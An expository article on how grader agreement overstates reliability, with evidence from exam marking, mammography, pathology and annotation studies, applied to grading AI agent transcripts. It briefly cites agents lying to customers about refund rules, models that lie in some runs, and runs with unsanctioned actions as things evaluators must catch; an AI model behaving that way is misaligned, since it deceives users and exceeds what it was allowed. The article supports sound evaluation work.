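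| Weight w on the first score | Correlation between scores | Spearman-Brown reliability of the mean | Real reliability of the mean | Real reliability of the second score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As w increases, the apparent reliability of the mean rises to 1 while its real reliability falls to that of a single grader. The last column shows that a second grader who gives equal weight to both judgements produces a score as reliable as the mean of two blind graders, because it is that mean. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, similarly found that people's judgements became more accurate when they used advice, although they gave their own opinions more weight. Consulting the first score can therefore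 be a sensible way to reach a final answer, but it is a mistake to average that answer with the first score again or to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

A weight of 0.5 gives an error correlation of 0.71, not 0.5, because the second grader's error is half the first grader's error plus half an independent one.

### The effective number of graders

Correlated errors also reduce what a team gains from hiring more graders. If k graders have equal error variances and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of their mean is (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)/k times that of a single grader. For n independent graders it would be 1/n times. Setting these equal gives the number of independent graders to which the k graders are equivalent:

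effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Suppose five graders read the same set of notes and their errors correlate at ρ = 0.5. They are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent graders. If a single grader's reliability, λ, is 0.6, the real reliability of the five graders' average is 0.71, compared with 0.88 for five blind graders. The observed ICC would be 0.8, and the Spearman-Brown formula would then overestimate the average's reliability as 0.95. Adding more graders who read the same notes hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

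The formula needs adjusting for the anchoring model, because the second grader's error variance is smaller than the first's. For this model, we can compare error variances directly. A single blind grader has an error variance of 0.4 and the mean of the two scores has 0.25, so the pair is equivalent to 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 blind graders.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives the general principle that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Recent measurements of that smaller number come from AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates it for nine language models from seven model families, using the formula above, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted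 it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not have raised the number above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

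These models' errors correlated even though the models did not read one another's answers. Human graders' errors can also correlate after shared training, and visible notes would add to that correlation. Human annotators did better in Kohli's study, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset.

A low effective number doesn't necessarily mean a panel is inaccurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and checked their choices against trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 and an effective number of 1.4 judges, yet their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8 and was right on 91.5%. The effective number measures how much the votes confirm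 one another, and a small panel of very good judges can still be more accurate than a larger panel that includes weaker ones.

Treating every vote as a separate observation can change a study's conclusion. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. On one part of the benchmark, 28% of resampled sets of 100 pairs were significant only under the first test. An evaluator who reports two gradings of 100 transcripts as 200 independent observations makes the same mistake.

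### Why more transcripts don't help

Adding transcripts makes the estimate more precise, but it converges to λ + (1 − λ) × ρ rather than λ. In the six-transcript example, B's revision raises ICC(3,1) from 0.71 to 0.92. If the mean squares stay constant as the sample grows, Shrout and Fleiss's method gives the following intervals.

| Transcripts | 95% interval for ICC(3,1) with visible scores |
|---|---|
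| 6 | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| 600 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

The confidence interval from six transcripts is wide enough to include the blind value of 0.71, but the interval from sixty transcripts excludes it. The larger study looks more rigorous, but its interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling transcripts. It doesn't account for A's influence on B, which is present in every transcript the team adds.

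### When the second grader deliberately differs

Visible notes can also lower the coefficient. A team might ask its second grader to look for mistakes in the first grader's work, and the second grader might then overcorrect away from the first score. In the anchoring model, this is a negative weight. With λ = 0.6 and w = −0.5, the second grader exaggerates every difference from the first score by half, and the correlation between the scores falls to 0.32. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives 0.48 for the reliability of the mean score.

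The real reliability of the mean is 0.71, the same as with w = 0.5. The mean now gives the second grader's judgement a weight of 0.75 and the first grader's 0.25, which reverses the earlier weights. Two teams could therefore have equally reliable average scores but report correlations of 0.89 and 0.32, because one team's second grader deferred to the first and the other team's contradicted the first. The contrarian's own score is less reliable than either average, at 0.38.

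Negatively correlated errors can help, because opposite errors cancel. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that standard explanations of why crowds make good estimates assume uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors. But a grader who disagrees for the sake of it also adds error, and in this example the added error outweighs the benefit.

### Copied error and shared evidence

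So far the first grader's notes have contained only a score. Suppose instead that they read "message 14: the agent cites a rule about opened packages that the company does not have". A second grader who had skimmed past message 14 now checks it and sees the lie. Agreement rises because the second grader makes one fewer mistake. This is shared evidence, which differs from copied error, where the second grader adopts the first one's conclusion whether or not it is right.

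*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) found that seeing other people's estimates narrowed the spread of 144 participants' answers and made them more confident, without making the group as a whole more accurate. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) describes how people place some confidence in a consensus even when the opinions behind it depend on each other. Other studies have found that social influence improves estimates, so agreement between graders could rise with or without an improvement in accuracy.

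Blind reliability, λ, offers a partial test. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores cannot exceed the square root of λ, because the first score still contains the first grader's errors. With λ = 0.6, this ceiling is 0.77, even if the notes make the second grader a perfect judge. The anchored graders' correlation of 0.89 is above the ceiling, so better evidence for the second grader could not explain it alone. This assumes that the first grader is as reliable as the blind graders used to estimate λ. If writing careful notes also made the first grader more accurate, the ceiling would be higher. A correlation below the ceiling leaves both explanations open.

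Transcripts with known answers allow a better test. The team compares second graders who see the first grader's notes with those who don't, separately for transcripts the first grader got right and transcripts the first grader got wrong.

| | First grader right | First grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copied error | Visible graders are more accurate than blind ones | Visible graders are less accurate |
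| Shared evidence | Visible graders are more accurate | Visible graders are no less accurate |

The right-hand column is the informative one, since copying a correct score and checking good evidence both help when the first grader is right.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with an AI assistant in the role of the first grader. People judged whether sentences written by a language model were factually accurate, and different groups saw different parts of the assistant's work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time where the assistant was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%. Only the first increase was statistically significant, which is the pattern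 expected from shared evidence. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they were right 86% of the time where it was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, as they would if they were copying its errors.

For human graders, this suggests passing on the message numbers and quotations but withholding the score and the argument for it. The result may not carry over fully, because a colleague's notes could be more or less persuasive than an AI assistant's. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the assistant's full output with its confidence made them less accurate overall.

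Shared quotations, like CAISI's lists of message numbers, can lead both graders to skip the rest of the log. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) addresses the general problem of experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information.

Without known answers, a change in agreement is hard to interpret. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators who received machine-made labels for ambiguous videos agreed with one another more than unassisted annotators (0.67 versus 0.62 on a measure of how well two sets of groupings match). The study found no loss of accuracy, but it measured accuracy against a consensus of all six annotators of each video. If the labels misled several annotators in the same way, the consensus would have shifted too, and the comparison could have missed the error.

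Shared material doesn't always raise agreement noticeably. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, reports a kappa of 0.59 when annotators saw hints from a model and 0.57 when the same annotators labelled 500 new samples without hints. The small difference suggests that the hints didn't inflate agreement much, but a few copied mistakes could have offset disagreements that the hints created elsewhere.

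## How strongly do second graders follow the first in experiments?

In the anchoring model, the damage depends on how much weight the second grader gives the first score. The closest measurements of that weight come from school examinations, because exam boards have long had to decide whether a second examiner should see the first one's marks. Medical studies are larger and can compare readers' judgments with the patient's actual condition. Recent annotation experiments replace the first grader with a language model.

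### Examiners who saw a partner's marks

Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, studied a GCSE English exam, usually taken at 16, and a more advanced Business Studies exam, both with a record of unreliable marking. In each subject, 32 examiners were to mark the same 100 scripts. Sixteen worked alone from clean copies. The other sixteen worked in pairs, and the second examiner in each pair received scripts with the first examiner's marks and comments on them. One Business Studies examiner dropped out, leaving seven of these pairs in that subject.

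In English, four of the eight visible pairs had correlations above 0.92 and two more above 0.87. The same sixteen examiners had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the rest of their group, so most second examiners' marks were much closer to their partner's than to the rest of the group's. Business Studies was similar, with four pairs above 0.94 and two more above 0.84, against a group average of about 0.80.

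Not everyone followed their partner. The standard deviations Fearnley reports imply that the marks within each of the last two English pairs correlated at about 0.7, which is within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that the same calculation gives for pairs of examiners who worked blind.

Visible partners also became more alike in strictness. Their average marks differed significantly in two of the eight English pairs and one of the seven Business Studies pairs, compared with five of eight blind pairs in each subject. Part of this difference comes from how Fearnley formed the pairs. Fearnley paired the blind examiners at random but used past records to form "targeted" visible pairs of examiners with similar consistency, ideally one severe and one lenient. Fearnley later re-paired the blind examiners in the same way, which allows a fairer comparison. In English, partners' averages were 3.1 marks apart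 in the random blind pairs, 2.1 in the targeted blind pairs and 1.1 in the visible pairs.

As an illustration, suppose that the blind reliability is 0.75 and the observed correlation is 0.92. The inflation formula from the previous section then gives an error correlation of (0.92 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.68. In the anchoring model, the second examiner would give the first mark a weight of about 0.45. Both results are calculated from assumed values, not measured. The 0.75 is probably a little high because it includes each examiner's correlation with their own partner. Using the blind group's average of about 0.70 instead would raise the error correlation to 0.73.

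Helpful comments probably can't explain all of this agreement. With a blind reliability of 0.75, shared evidence alone could raise agreement to at most 0.87, and four English pairs were clearly above that. Unless the first examiners in those pairs were unusually reliable, some of the agreement came from second examiners copying their errors.

Seniority may not protect examiners from the influence of earlier marks. In each subject, one senior examiner marked scripts that already carried two other examiners' marks. In English, his marks correlated with theirs at 0.92 and 0.96, and with those of the whole visible group at 0.83 on average. His average mark was 33.6, close to their 32.4 and 32.5, while a senior examiner who worked from clean copies averaged 35.1. The influence was weaker in Business Studies, where the two correlations were 0.81 and 0.88 and the group average was 0.78.

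### Did the second mark improve the result?

Exam boards consider double marking because the average of two marks should be closer to the right mark than either one alone. Fearnley measured how far marks were, on average, from those of the senior examiner who had worked from clean copies. The English paper was out of 54 marks and the Business Studies paper out of 55.

| Arrangement | English: one examiner | English: mean of two | English: gain | Business: one examiner | Business: mean of two | Business: gain |
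|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, random pairs | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Blind, targeted pairs | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Visible, targeted pairs | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

The gains are as Fearnley reports them, so they don't always match the rounded distances. The bottom two rows are the fairest comparison because both use targeted pairs. When second markers could see the first marks, the gain fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in English and from 0.6 to nothing in Business Studies. Even the largest gain was worth only about a sixth of a grade, and Fearnley doubted that double marking would justify its cost.

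In English, the visible pairs' final marks were 3.4 marks from the senior examiner's, hardly worse than the 3.3 for the targeted blind pairs. This fits the anchoring model, in which visible scores inflate an average's apparent reliability far more than they reduce its real reliability.

The Business Studies result is harder to interpret because the visible group was generous from the start. Its average mark was 28.2, compared with 25.6 for the blind group and 22.8 for the senior examiner. Averaging two generous marks gives another generous mark, so the second mark might have added little even if the partners had worked blind.

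Different people marked in the visible and blind groups, so differences between the markers may explain some of the contrast. There was also no agreed true mark, so Fearnley tried six definitions, based on the senior examiners' marks, the group averages and combinations of them, and found significant differences in both subjects. The two senior Business Studies examiners' marks had a correlation of only 0.77, so a mark closer to the senior examiner's is closer to one experienced person's opinion.

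Marking essays is a good analogy for grading transcripts because in both jobs a person applies written criteria to a long piece of free text, and an examiner's marginal comments are much like a grader's notes. But exam marks spread over a wide range, whereas many safety rubrics require a yes-or-no judgment about something rare.

### The same examiners under both conditions

Using the same examiners under both conditions removes one of these weaknesses. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, gave two senior examiners 200 scripts, 100 with the original marks and comments and 100 with them removed. Removing them made what Murphy called a "considerable difference" to how well the examiners' marks agreed with the originals. According to Fearnley, the only possible doubt is that the two conditions used different scripts.

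In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007), two senior examiners in each subject re-marked the same 200 scripts. Each examiner saw the original marks and comments on a different 100, so every script got one visible and one blind re-mark. The subjects were English literature, which required judgements of quality, and Classical Greek, where examiners mostly looked for specified answers.

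| Comparison with the original mark | English, blind | English, visible | Greek, blind | Greek, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Exactly the same mark | 3% | 36% | 17% | 50% |
| Difference large enough for a third examiner | 51.5% | 11.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

When second examiners could see the original marks, English had almost the same kappa as Greek had under blind marking. Anyone who saw only those two coefficients could have concluded that the two papers were about equally easy to mark consistently. Four-fifths of the English disputes that would have gone to a third examiner also disappeared, as the bottom row shows.

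The correlation rose by 0.27 in English but by less than 0.04 in Greek. Yet the inflation formula gives an error correlation of about 0.8 for both. Greek examiners may have followed the original marks just as closely, but those marks contained much less error to copy.

Two assistant examiners also marked the English scripts blind, so their marks are an independent check. The senior examiners' marks correlated with the assistants' at 0.68 when the seniors worked blind and at 0.74 when they could see the original marks. Seeing the original marks therefore seems to have made the seniors a little more accurate, but much less than the jump from 0.66 to 0.93 would suggest.

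These numbers fit the anchoring model closely. The three blind correlations in English average 0.68. If that is the blind reliability and the second examiner gives the first mark a weight of 0.5, the model predicts a correlation of 0.92 with the original mark and 0.74 with an independent examiner. The observed values were 0.93 and 0.74. The close fit could be partly luck, since there were only two senior examiners, and useful comments could have produced some of the pattern.

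Vidal Rodeiro suggests that examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier judgement, or that they may see why the first examiner gave a mark and be happy to agree. Seeing the marks didn't save time, although some examiners had expected it to. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour with or without them.

*Examiners' annotations* cites Laming's suggestion that earlier annotations influence examiners when the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. If so, a safety grader would be most likely to follow a colleague on borderline cases, such as a half-true statement about a refund. Those are also the cases where evaluators most need a second opinion.

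### Second readers in breast screening

Breast cancer screening is closer to safety evaluation in one respect, because the readers are looking for something rare. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second for 34% of the women. If the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the final decision.

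When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in 74.7% of cases if the first reader's decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not the decision was visible. Seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall.

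This effect is much weaker than the one in the exam studies. Kappa, calculated from the recall and disagreement rates in the paper, was about 0.62 when second readers were blind to the first reader's decision and 0.66 when they could see it. In the copying model, that increase would mean second readers copied a little over a tenth of the first reader's decisions. The effect may be weaker because second readers learn less from a recall decision than from a script full of comments. The readers were also very experienced, since the programme requires each to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

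Even weak copying can affect patients, because a second reader who copies a mistaken decision to recall a woman prevents the third opinion that might have overturned it. When the second reader worked blind, the odds of recall were about 8% lower for a 60-year-old woman at her first screening (odds ratio 0.923) and about 13% lower for women of average age who had attended before (0.869). Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blind and 20.6% when the first decision was visible. Cancer detection did not clearly differ between the two conditions.

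These comparisons are observational, mostly between centres that chose to use blind reading and centres that did not. Where the second reader was blind, the first readers also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. The centres may therefore have differed in other ways, such as the experience of their staff. In the six centres that used both methods, the odds ratio was 0.883, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

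A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe had a different outcome because the screening programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blind reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for visible reading, but the share of women recalled unnecessarily rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. A safety team that accepts a flag from any grader should similarly expect blind grading to catch more problems and raise more false alarms. If the team sends disagreements to a third grader instead, blind grading may mainly reduce false alarms, as it seems to have done in England.

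Researchers measuring how much readers independently agree have reason to exclude cases in which one reader could see the other's reading. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which uses data from the same English trial, included only patients whose readers were blind to each other's interpretations.

### Pathologists who saw another diagnosis

Randomisation avoids the problem of comparing centres. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore and colleagues (2022) recruited 149 specialists in diagnosing skin biopsies. Each classified 18 samples on a five-class scale from benign to invasive melanoma, without seeing anyone else's opinion. At least a year later, they received the same slides again without being told they were the same. For a random subset, they also saw a real diagnosis by another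 specialist, which the researchers had chosen to be more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis.

Participants who saw a more severe prior diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class as when they saw no prior diagnosis. Those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class. The comparison with unassisted second readings is essential because pathologists sometimes change their minds without outside influence.

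The trial also shows that participants copied errors. According to The Hospitalist (2022), when participants' first diagnosis had matched the expert consensus, seeing a more severe and therefore wrong diagnosis made them 1.96 times as likely to raise the severity. When their first diagnosis had been wrong, the ratio was 1.46. The confidence intervals overlap, so participants may not have been more suggestible when they were right, but they were clearly still influenced.

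The participants also didn't know how suggestible they were. About 31% had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Their risk ratio for moving up was 1.29, compared with 1.64 for the others, but the difference wasn't significant, and the two groups were almost equally likely to be swayed downward. Hiding a colleague's score is therefore better than asking graders to ignore it.

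The size of these effects doesn't translate directly into a higher kappa. The prior diagnosis in the trial always conflicted with the participant's own, whereas two graders in an ordinary study would often have agreed anyway. The cases were also difficult. In the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*, Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, speculates that this difficulty explains the large effects, and adds that second opinions matter most in difficult cases. Second opinions matter in much the same way for ambiguous transcripts. However, a transcript grader can cite a specific message for a colleague to check, and a biopsy slide has no equivalent, so pathologists may have had fewer ways to check a colleague's reasoning.

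Hiding the first report also has a drawback. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the report may contain critical information and that whether to read it should depend on the case. Elmore suggests that the second pathologist examine the sample without the report "at least initially".

### Annotators who saw a language model's label

Safety teams increasingly have a machine's label before any person reads the transcript. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how such labels affect human judgement in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. People labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, for example about vaccine decisions in New York. One group saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or labels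 already highlighted in the interface. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

The suggestions significantly changed the distribution of labels, and the human majority moved closer to the model's labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if people checked an automated judge while looking at its verdicts. The judge would score better because its verdicts had influenced the labels it was scored against.

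Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. On the New York excerpts, they took between 66 and 91 seconds per item, compared with 54 without suggestions, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators got about 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. Such checks can catch annotators who aren't paying attention, but not attentive ones who defer to a plausible suggestion.

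*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weaker effect in a more objective task, where annotators had to correct a machine's labels. They were only slightly inclined to leave errors uncorrected to save effort. The accuracy of the first few suggestions had no lasting effect on how they treated later ones, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI did matter, but more than half the annotators had not taken the survey that measured them.

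*More Than Sum of Its Parts*, the hate-speech study that found similar kappas with and without a model's hints, concludes that the hints did little to reinforce the model's views. That doesn't follow, because kappa measured only the annotators' agreement with one another, not with the model. The researchers also didn't randomise the comparison. After they filtered the annotations, kappa was 0.94 in both conditions, which leaves little room to see a difference.

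The excerpts that Schroeder and colleagues used averaged 592 characters, while an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of messages. Graders of long transcripts have more reason to rely on a machine's label because checking it takes longer. But they may defer less when applying a precise rubric than when answering a question about the themes of a conversation.

Some safety researchers already hide automated labels from human annotators. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, had three annotators produce 624 labels for 219 items without seeing any automated judge's output. The researchers also ran a program to check that no labels had leaked into the annotators' files. On one measure of attack success, the annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.85, and a panel of automated judges agreed with their consensus at 0.92. Annotators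 copying the judges cannot explain either figure.

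## What does agreement on one shared transcript leave out?

Hiding notes and machine labels removes one cause of false agreement, but both graders still read the same transcript. Suppose both score one refund conversation 8 out of 10 for deceptiveness while working blind. Their agreement is good evidence that this conversation deserves about an 8, but no evidence about what the agent would have done in a second conversation, or with a customer who asked to see the refund policy.

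An intraclass correlation (ICC) can be high even when a model's behavior varies from run to run. If each model in an evaluation contributes one transcript, a model that happened to lie in its only run looks the same as a model that lies in every run. The ICC combines differences between models and differences between runs into the transcript variance, which it counts as true variance rather than grading error. Two blind graders of one transcript therefore test only the scoring of that transcript.

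### A shared recording or a second interview

Psychiatrists have the same problem with diagnoses. To test whether a diagnosis is reliable, researchers can have a second clinician either rate a recording of the first interview or conduct a second interview with the patient. *A Systematic Review of Sleep–Wake Disorder Diagnostic Criteria Reliability Studies* sorts the research in its field into these two designs.

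*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of measuring agreement between clinicians. The mean kappa across diagnoses was 0.80 when a second clinician rated an audio recording of the first interview (49 patients), and 0.47 when a different clinician conducted a separate interview (218 patients). If we treat kappa as a share of variance, about a third of the variation in diagnoses came from the particular interview. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups differed in size and may have differed in other ways.

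Part of the gap may arise because a recording hints at the interviewer's conclusions. Structured interviews usually have rules for skipping questions once a symptom seems to be absent. Someone who listens to the recording never hears answers to the skipped questions and can guess what the interviewer concluded, a little as if they could see the interviewer's notes.

The field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, relied entirely on separate interviews. In the earlier DSM-IV trials, reliability tests often had two clinicians watch the same videotape. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports kappas of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Of the 23 diagnoses with reasonably precise estimates, nine had a kappa below 0.40. New wording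 can't explain the low kappa for depression, because its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV.

The DSM-IV trials also differed from the DSM-5 trials in using structured interviews, highly trained clinicians and carefully selected patients. According to Psychiatric News, some earlier trials compared people who clearly had a disorder with people who clearly did not, which left out the ambiguous cases where most errors occur. Some of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials was about how to classify symptoms. One clinician might diagnose a patient with four disorders while another attributed all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. Two clinicians watching the same videotape could disagree in this way too.

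Separate interviews don't always produce low kappas. Before the DSM-5 results came out, Kraemer and colleagues wrote that a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 would be "cause for celebration". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a 2012 letter co-written by two researchers from the DSM-III trial, replied that DSM-III's results from separate interviews had already met that standard. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that repeated a standardised interview with the same people. The pooled kappa from 46 of them was 0.69, or 0.65 for mental disorders other than substance use disorders. Results varied widely between studies, but the 0.47 in *Method Matters* is lower than usual for this kind of interview.

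Giving graders identical material doesn't guarantee high agreement. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Interview style and patients' willingness to talk could not have caused any of this disagreement, because everyone read the same text. Low agreement on a shared transcript is therefore a sign of trouble with the grading. Even when agreement is high, it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour varies between runs.

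### Did the patients change between interviews?

One drawback of separate interviews is that a patient may recover or get worse between them, which would lower kappa even if both clinicians were right. In the DSM-5 trials, the two interviews were four hours to two weeks apart. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) explains that the designers wanted a gap long enough for the two clinicians' errors to be independent and short enough that few patients would recover or develop a new disorder.

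Real changes in patients probably explain little of the disagreement. In *Method Matters*, patients' self-reported symptoms were stable between interviews, and changes in them were not associated with changes in diagnosis. Xie and colleagues found that the length of time between interviews did not explain why reliability differed between studies.

A better explanation is that patients with the same illness give different answers. *The Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women for DSM‐5 and ICD‐11* (Schwesig, Velten and Hoyer, 2023) cites an earlier study by Suppiger and colleagues in which differences in what patients said accounted for 42% of the mismatches between repeated interviews.

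Schwesig and colleagues' own experiment used fictional patients, whose conditions could not change between interviews. They gave 32 amateur actresses case descriptions of about 500 words each. Two diagnosticians interviewed each actress separately, and two others watched a video of one of the interviews. For four diagnoses in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, the average kappa was 0.82 between separate interviews and 0.97 among people who shared an interview. For three DSM-5 diagnoses, the averages were 0.70 and 0.68, so sharing an interview did not improve agreement. The experiment gives limited support to the idea that separate interviews lower agreement even when the patient stays the same, because it had only 32 cases and used different versions of kappa for the two designs.

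Ten of the 32 actresses departed from their descriptions, mostly by making symptoms seem more or less severe than scripted. These departures accounted for 32 of the 43 wrong ICD-11 decisions, and a single mistake often affected every rating of that actress. Two people who watched the same flawed performance could easily agree on the wrong diagnosis.

Like one of these actresses, a language model can behave differently from one run to the next without having changed. A developer may update a model without renaming it, but an evaluator can usually guard against this by testing a fixed version, which makes the objection about changing patients much weaker. An agent that lies in one run and tells the truth in the next still has the same tendency to lie, and a useful evaluation has to estimate how often it does.

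### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the analysis of variance behind the ICC to several sources of variation at once. The evaluator first decides what a score should generalise to, such as a model's behaviour across all the runs it might have produced. Lasting differences between models count as signal, and all other variation counts as error. The evaluator can reduce the error from each source only by sampling more of that source.

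Suppose that scores have a total variance of 1, with 0.3 from differences between models, 0.4 from differences between runs of the same model and 0.3 from grading error. The graders work blind, are equally strict and make independent errors. If two of them score the same transcripts, everything except grading error counts as real:

agreement on shared transcripts = (0.3 + 0.4) / (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.70

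If the score is supposed to describe the model, variation between runs counts as error:

reliability of one graded run = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.30

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An evaluator who reports 0.70 as the reliability of a comparison between models overstates the true figure by more than a factor of two.

This mistake gets worse when the models' behaviour varies more between runs, because the added variance makes the graders appear more reliable. If the variance between runs doubled to 0.8, agreement on shared transcripts would rise to 0.79, while the reliability of one run as a measure of the model would fall to 0.21.

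### More graders or more runs?

For n runs of each model and m graders per run, the formula becomes:

reliability = model variance / (model variance + run variance / n + grading variance / (n × m))

A second grader on the same run halves the grading-error variance but leaves the run variance at 0.4, so reliability rises from 0.30 to 0.3/0.85 = 0.35. Having the second grader score a second run instead halves both variances and raises reliability to 0.3/0.65 = 0.46. Adding graders to a single run can't match this, because even with no grading error, reliability would be only 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

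The next table shows four ways to use ten gradings per model.

| Runs per model | Graders per run | Reliability as a measure of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 |

For a fixed number of gradings, spreading them over more runs always helps if runs vary at all, but the cost of producing runs can change which design is better. With the variances in the example, a second grader on each run is worth the money only if producing a run costs more than about 2.7 times as much as grading it. Stanford AIMS Lab treats test items as cheap and human raters as expensive, which is realistic for a short chat. A long agent run in a specially built environment may cost far more than an hour of a grader's time.

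Reliability also depends on who grades the extra runs. Suppose that 0.1 of the grading variance comes from graders' reactions to particular models, such as one grader's dislike of a model's apologetic tone, and the other 0.2 from mistakes on individual transcripts. If one person grades all ten runs of a model, that person's reaction affects every score and reliability is 0.65. If ten people each grade one run, it is 0.81. Assigning a different grader to each model would be particularly bad, because nobody could separate the grader's taste from the model's behaviour.

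Evaluators still need to grade some runs twice to separate the sources of error. A pilot study might have two runs of each model and two blind graders for every run. In the example, two graders' scores for the same run would have a covariance of 0.7, and different graders' scores for different runs of the same model would have a covariance of 0.3. The difference, 0.4, is the run variance. With only one run per model, evaluators can't estimate the run variance, however many graders read that run.

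### How much does an AI model's behaviour vary?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Stanford AIMS Lab says this noise is usually minimal for questions with a right or wrong answer, because most models answer them consistently, but matters more for open-ended work. Conversations and agent runs are open-ended even if the grader only labels them yes or no. A small difference in an early message can change the simulated customer's reply and the rest of the conversation.

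Only 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's cybersecurity challenge contained unsanctioned actions, which gives a sense of how much runs can vary. If every run had the same 8% chance of containing one, an evaluator who read a single run would find nothing wrong 92% of the time, and another grader reading the same run would agree. The evaluator would need to read about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. The real chances probably differed from run to run, so these numbers are only illustrative.

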